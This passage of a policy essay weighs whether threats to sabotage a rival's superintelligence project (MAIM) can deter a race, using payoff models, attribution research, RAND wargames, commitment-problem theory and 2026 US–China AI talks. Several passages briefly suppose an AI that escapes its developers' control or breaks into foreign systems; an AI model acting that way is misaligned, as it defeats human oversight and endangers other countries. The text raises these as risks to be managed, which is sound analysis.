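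Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend such threats, reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state trying to stop it is acting in self-defense. If norms change as they expect, a state will be able to justify sabotage to its own public and to other countries.

This argument could make retaliation less likely in the game. If the leader's citizens believed that their government had provoked the attack, the government might lose less than 35 in standing by accepting it, and would then have no reason of its own to hit back. But a foreign power would have just attacked their country, and their government would probably tell them that the project was peaceful, so the defenders' moral argument might not persuade them even if it is correct. Delaney adds that strikes on another country's civilian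 AI projects are far outside current norms, although cyberattacks are not.

### What Delaney's 25 percent means

In December 2025, Delaney estimated the odds for the same sequence of decisions, giving a 70 percent chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that it then takes effective action, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. The chance of all three is 25.2 percent.

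Delaney describes the three premises as "largely independent" before multiplying their probabilities, but they don't need to be independent, because his second and third figures each assume that the earlier premises are true. Similarly, if there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and an 80 percent chance that a woman carries an umbrella when it rains, there is a 40 percent chance of both, even though whether she carries the umbrella depends on the rain.

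Raising any one of the figures by ten percentage points increases the result to about 29 percent, and lowering any one by the same amount reduces it to 21 or 22 percent. Raising all three gives 39 percent, and lowering all three gives 15 percent. Because the figures are connected, a single event could easily change two of them together. For example, if the United States credibly promised severe retaliation, it would be less likely to back down, and China, knowing this, would be less likely to attack. If both of those figures fell to 40 percent, the result would be 11 percent.

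It is less clear which outcome the 25 percent refers to. Delaney describes it as the chance of a delay of at least six months, but his second premise already requires Chinese attacks to cause such a delay, so his first two figures alone put that chance at 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17 percentage points cover cases where the attacks cause the delay but the United States does not back down, some of which might end in war.

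The definition also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's defenders most want, which is that the United States never makes a bid because it fears sabotage. China would then have no reason to attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney acknowledges that if the American government thought it very likely that China would attack and that the United States would then have to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not visibly. But his numbers measure how often a confrontation would end in a particular way, and are little help in estimating how often fear would prevent one.

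### Retaliation without a known culprit

Pledged retaliation requires the leader to know who sabotaged its project, while MAIM does not. In the three-move game, retaliation reduces the rival's payoff by 45 if the leader identifies it. A rival with baseline stakes will hold off if it thinks it has more than an 11 percent chance of being caught, which outweighs its margin of 5. The leader needs the most reliable attribution against the rivals that are hardest to deter. If the rival's loss were 150, its margin would be 40, and the leader would have to catch it at least 89 percent of the time.

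Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky studied this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), using a model inspired by cyberwarfare. Several possible attackers each decide whether to attack a defender. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack happened and who did it, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

One of their main results is that aggression by one attacker encourages the others. Suppose the leader retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked it, and its evidence points to the right country 80 percent of the time. If China and Russia are equally likely to attack, evidence pointing to China means China is 80 percent likely to be guilty, and the leader retaliates. If Russia becomes three times as likely to attack as China, the same evidence means China is only 57 percent likely to be guilty.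 The leader therefore doesn't retaliate, so China can attack more safely.

They also found that better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose investigators identify the culprit correctly 80 percent of the time, and the leader punishes whomever they name. They then adopt new methods that prove who was responsible for 60 percent of attacks but reveal nothing about the other 40 percent. Their best guess is still right 80 percent of the time on average, but the leader won't act on a coin toss, so it now punishes the culprit in only 60 percent of cases. Committing in advance to retaliate helps the defender in the model, but it should not commit to retaliating more after every kind of evidence. Retaliating on weak evidence would often punish the innocent, and a state that expects punishment whether or not it attacks has less reason to refrain.

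### When several rivals could act

Deterrence would seem to be stronger when more than one rival can sabotage the leader's project. If China fails to notice a bid for dominance, Russia may still detect it, and hardening a datacenter against one country's methods may not protect it against another's.

But each rival would rather let another take the risk. Suppose two rivals have both detected a bid. A successful attack by either would protect both, but only a rival that attacks faces war. If one is sure to attack, the other does better to stay out, because attacking would bring it a loss of 65 and prevent a loss of only 21. If the two cannot agree on who will attack, there is an equilibrium in which each attacks at random about 10 percent of the time. Their combined chance of stopping the project is then 14 percent, compared with 70 percent when a single rival attacks because it knows nobody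 else will. A leader that expects this can race and gain about 74 on average.

The result changes if the rivals fear the leader's success more. If each would lose 200 from it, each attacks about 77 percent of the time, and together they stop 78 percent of the bids they detect. Racing is then worth −41 to the leader. Two very frightened rivals therefore deter the leader better than one does, though two mildly frightened rivals may not deter it at all.

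The rivals could avoid each waiting for another to act if they agreed on who should do so, or if their stakes differed so much that the answer was obvious. Russia might be the natural saboteur because its own AI industry is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. China could then benefit from a Russian attack without taking the risk itself. If attacks were hard to attribute, the rivals would be less tempted to wait, because a bystander might suffer retaliation for an attack it had not carried out.

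### How players behave in simulated crises

Nobody has observed governments making these decisions about superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from role-playing exercises. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the academics behind Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about advanced AI development, found that governments that fell behind sometimes took military action against the one in the lead.

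The American research organization RAND has run several exercises that test parts of the sequence. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions from 2025 in which players acted as senior American officials. They learned that China had an AI system that was rapidly closing the security flaws American spies relied on. Cyberattacks then hit American industries and Taiwan, but the players could not tell whether China, an AI outside its control or someone else was responsible. Many still argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for using American access to Chinese networks before they lost it.

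These players played the rival, and their behavior supports the claim that a state that feels threatened would attack. It also suggests that the state would attack before it knew much about what it was attacking. In another exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed artificial general intelligence would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the game, in which a rival's willingness to attack rises with its expected loss.

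Another set of exercises put American officials in the position of the target. RAND researchers ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, in which a Chinese influence campaign led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time. A rival that expected this confusion would take a pledge of swift retaliation less seriously.

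A newer RAND game, Breakwater, deals directly with attacks on a competitor's AI projects. According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, April 2026), researchers designed the game to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater cannot yet supply the probabilities that the three-move game needs. Further plays could help most by varying what each side has promised beforehand, because in the three-move game a believed promise of retaliation is enough to make a leader race when it would otherwise hold back.

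## Whether reassurance, resilience or agreement could do better than threats

In the baseline game, each state loses 500 in a war, five times what the leader could win or the rival could lose without one. Almost any peaceful division of the benefits of superintelligence would therefore be better for both than fighting. But the leader would have to promise to respect the division even after becoming strong enough to ignore it, and the rival has little reason to believe that promise.

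### Why states may fight when both would prefer a deal

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive that some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off. One reason is that each side hides how strong or determined it is, so each misjudges what the other would accept. Another is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot make a binding promise not to demand better terms once it is stronger, so a declining state may start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning.

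Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a condition for how large the shift has to be. The declining state attacks if

*R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub> > *T* − (*D* + *R*<sub>1</sub>).

Here *T* is the total value of what the states are dividing, and *D* and *R*<sub>1</sub> are what the declining and rising states can expect from fighting now. *R*<sub>2</sub> is what the rising state can expect from fighting later, valued as of today. The left side is how much the rising state gains from the shift in power. The right side is what a war now would destroy, which is also the most a bargain could save.

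Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, of which 20 comes before a shift in power and 80 after it. Each state loses 10 by fighting, and the winner takes everything still to come. The rising state would win 40 percent of the time now and 90 percent of the time later. If they fight now, the declining state expects 50 (60 − 10) and the rising state 30 (40 − 10), so war destroys 20. If they wait, the rising state will accept no less than 62 of the later 80, because it could expect that much from fighting then (72 − 10). Even if the rising state gives up all of the early 20, the declining state gets only 38 (20 + 18). That is less than the 50 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

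In Powell's terms, the shift is worth 32 to the rising state (62 − 30), which is more than the 20 that peace would save. Both states would have preferred a 60–40 split to war, but the rising state would not have kept to it. If its chance of winning were to rise to only 70 percent, the shift would be worth 16, and the two states could have reached a lasting deal.

In a race for superintelligence, the leader is the rising state and the rival is the declining one. A maiming attack is a limited preventive attack, and analysts disagree about how likely states are to go beyond it. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, places Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and their coauthors among those who consider it least likely.

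In the baseline game, the leader could prevent an attack by giving up a small share of the prize, if it could bind itself to do so. At a 12 percent risk of war, the rival attacks a bid only if it would lose more than about 93 from the leader's success. If the leader could guarantee the rival a tenth of the prize, the rival would lose 90 and would not attack.

The guarantee would prevent an attack, but it would leave the rival much worse off than a successful threat would. Without the fear of sabotage, the leader would race, and the rival would lose 90 instead of nothing. Reassurance therefore helps the rival only if it cuts that loss to far below 90, or if the threat would have failed anyway.

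### Signals that a leader would not abuse its advantage

Patell and Guest study the commitment problem as a signaling game. State A, which they identify with the United States, is on course for a decisive strategic advantage. State A is either restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating state B, or aggressive, and would gain a lot. State B does not know which. State A first sends a signal that requires some sacrifice, and state B then either starts a preventive conflict or waits. If state B waits, state A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

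Suppose that an aggressive state A would gain 100 by dominating state B, that state B would lose 100, and that each would lose 60 in a preventive conflict. Without any signal, state B fights if it thinks state A is more than 60 percent likely to be aggressive. The table applies these numbers to the four kinds of signal that Patell and Guest take from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When state A pays | Example | Can it reassure state B? |
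|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it dominates state B | A public vow that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | Yes, if the penalty is at least 100 |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it gets the money back if it shows restraint | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least 100 |

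Sunk costs fail because an aggressive state has more to gain from being left alone. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 60 to avoid the conflict, while an aggressive one would accept up to 160 because it would also win the 100. The aggressive state can therefore match any cost a restrained state would accept, so state B learns nothing. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs don't reveal state A's intentions either, but they change its incentives. If dominating state B brings a penalty of 100 or more, even an aggressive state A does at least as well by holding back. Whether or not it is aggressive, state A accepts the penalty in advance because refusing would start a conflict. State B then has no reason to attack.

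State B can tell the two types apart only in a special case, when an aggressive state would rather fight at once than accept a penalty for using its advantage. It would make that choice if it expected to lose 70 by leaving the advantage unused while others caught up, and if the penalty were at least 160. A restrained state would still accept the penalty, so a refusal would reveal an aggressive state, but the result would be war.

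A penalty of the right size may be impossible to arrange. One difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which penalties that look large today may be trivial to a state with superintelligence. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that dominates them. A deposit is more concrete, but it would matter less after a huge economic boom, and a dominant state might take it back by force. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them, while the United States kept using them remotely. They also mention prized historical artifacts, which would not become more plentiful as the economy grew.

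State A's intentions may also change, for instance after an election. State B will wait only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from conflict divided by its loss from domination. With the numbers above, the limit is 60 percent. If state B feared for its survival and so put its loss from domination at 1,000, the limit would be 6 percent. Many governments would think the chance of a new American president changing course was higher than that.

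A stronger form of reassurance would make domination impossible. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, and AI systems that would refuse to help design offensive weapons. Nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also need proof that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, which would require very intrusive inspections.

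Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure what superintelligence could do or how the United States would use it. They propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents on how American AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. They admit that some signals could backfire, since new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming.

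The baseline game supports this hope only for rivals with moderate fears. A rival that would lose 100 if the leader dominated it will attack only if it is more than 93 percent sure that the leader would use its advantage, so even weak reassurance could be enough. If the rival would lose 1,000, it will attack when it is more than about 9 percent sure, and a few new rules would hardly satisfy it.

The leader's good intentions also don't prevent loss of control. Suppose the rival fully trusts the leader's intentions but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader's AI will escape control, in which case the rival would lose 500. The rival's expected loss from the project is 100, so it still has reason to attack.

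### Three alternatives in the baseline game

Other critics of MAIM have proposed strategies of their own. Mazarr's combines mutual restraint with resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand the dangers of the race however it unfolds. Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but move the red line earlier. Each strategy changes different numbers in the baseline game.

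| Strategy | What changes | Does the rival still threaten sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| Mazarr's restraint and resilience | The prize (*V*) and the loss (*L*) are smaller because the states stay level, and sabotage succeeds less often (*s*) | No, both states promise not to attack |
| AGI Rideout | A prepared state loses less if it falls behind (*L*), and sabotage against it succeeds less often (*s*) | It has less reason to |
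| Abecassis's earlier red lines | The rival detects and stops more violations (*d* and *s*), but the leader gives up something by holding back | Yes, and at an earlier stage |

Under Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would gather better intelligence and try not to fall far behind. Both would also prepare their societies for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI projects, whereas MAIM's defenders want projects to stay vulnerable. He doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of targets involved without using nuclear weapons.

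The strategy depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. If he is right, the rival might lose only 50 from the leader's next advance. Sabotage would then spare it a loss of 35 on average but cause it an expected loss of 65, so the rival could easily keep a promise not to attack.

But the promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. If a breakthrough raised the rival's loss to 200, sabotage would save it 140, and keeping the promise would leave it 75 worse off than attacking. This is the same commitment problem, but now the rival is the state that cannot bind itself. Resilience could remove the temptation only if it lowered sabotage's chance of success to about a third, and it would then also protect a leader that did intend to dominate.

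Mazarr concedes that promises alone would be too weak, and that crossing a single profound threshold could change both governments' calculations. The rough estimates of AI's acceleration in 2026 fit his picture of gradual change for now, but they also suggest the acceleration has been getting closer to sustaining itself.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, is meant to help the United States avoid disaster and keep its options open. They want to make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. The strategy is inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they say it is not meant to win the AI race or slow it.

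Suppose such preparations halve what a state would lose by coming second, from 100 to 50. The state no longer has reason to attack, so the leader races and the state loses 50 without a war. This is worse for the state than perfect deterrence, under which it would lose nothing, but better than the equilibrium with false alarms, in which it expected to lose 62 and there was a 6 percent chance of war in each period. On these numbers, preparing to come second is better than relying on threats if intelligence is poor and the burden of preparing is less than 12.

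The strategy might fail against a large enough lead, because a state with superintelligence could invent new weapons quickly. A country could prepare well for the threats it knew about and face different ones a few months later.

The effects of AGI Rideout also depend on who adopts it. Frelinger and Mueller are advising the United States, which is currently ahead. If American preparations lowered the chance of successful sabotage to 50 percent, China could no longer deter an American bid, whatever the risk of war, but it would still lose 100 if the bid succeeded. China would lose less only if it made similar preparations itself.

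### Drawing the line earlier

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis goes much further than adjusting MAIM and proposes to deter advanced AI development altogether, by controlling the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. He begins with a 2023 TIME article by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. Abecassis argues that a rival that waits for an intelligence recursion is responding at the last possible moment, with little margin for error.

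An earlier line gives the rival more time and larger targets. Suppose the rival now detects 95 percent of violations and stops 85 percent of those it attacks, while the leader gives up 20 in benefits from AI by respecting the line, more than in the baseline. Deterrence is then less fragile, because the threat works at any risk of war between about 7 and 16 percent, compared with 9.75 to 13 percent in the baseline.

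The main objection is that the leader may have to give up too much. If it lost more than about 62 by respecting the line, no level of war risk would make the threat work. A government that expected AI to drive its economy and modernize its army could easily put the loss that high. Abecassis admits that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

A large datacenter is also weaker evidence of a bid for dominance than a recursion. If only half of all violations would lead to dominance, the prize and the loss would each average 50, and the rival would attack only if the risk of war were below 7.5 percent. A milder threat could still deter the leader, but the workable range for the risk of war would shrink to about 5 to 7.5 percent.

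Abecassis suggests combining threats with assurances and a share of the benefits. If other states gave the leader benefits worth 15 for respecting the line, the leader's loss from doing so would fall from 20 to 5. A threat would then need to carry only about a 4 percent risk of war to deter the leader, down from about 7 percent, so states could rely on less dangerous threats.

### Threats as a route to agreement

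MAIM's defenders also want a verified agreement eventually, and they think the threat of sabotage is the way to get one.

The game supports part of this. Without the threat of sabotage, a leader that agreed not to race would give up 95 in payoff. Under the threat, the leader gains nothing by racing, and false alarms hurt it even when it holds back. It therefore has a reason to sign an agreement that would show it isn't racing.

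Inspections would also make the threat more effective. If they raised the rival's chance of detecting a bid from 80 to 95 percent, the minimum risk of war needed to deter the leader would fall from 9.75 to about 6 percent. States could then enforce the agreement with milder measures than they needed before.

Critics answer that threats may prevent the agreement they are meant to produce. MIRI calls the reasoning circular. Mazarr expects that under MAIM each side would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. That suspicion would make inspections harder to accept, because an inspector who can confirm what a datacenter is doing can also learn how best to disable it.

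Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja treat distrust as fixed, without considering whether states could deliberately build trust. They also cite Schelling's point that deterrence needs a credible promise as well as a credible threat, since a state has no reason to comply if it expects an attack anyway. MAIM therefore needs some reassurance to work. The leader has to believe that its rival will leave an ordinary AI project alone, even if it doesn't believe the rival is friendly.

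### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China are talking about AI without publicly threatening each other's projects. They began a new AI dialogue in September 2026, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

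On November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). But when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they had still not settled the details of the incident channel (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). The governments had scheduled the next round of talks for November 27.

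The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

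Even the incident channel will need rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. One likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country.

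Such a channel could keep a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would make an accidental war less likely, but it would not show whether a company had started an intelligence recursion. Shared testing methods might help more, because the two governments would need a common way to measure AI before they could agree on a red line. Neither the channel nor the shared methods would commit a state to hold back.

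Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA, he believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, which leaves little room for a line as early as the one Abecassis proposes.

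American policy is also meant to preserve the lead that China has reason to fear. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Beijing called the restrictions "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, defended them and said American laboratories needed to stay ahead. In Powell's terms, the United States is trying to enlarge the shift in power while offering China few guarantees about how it would use the power it gained.
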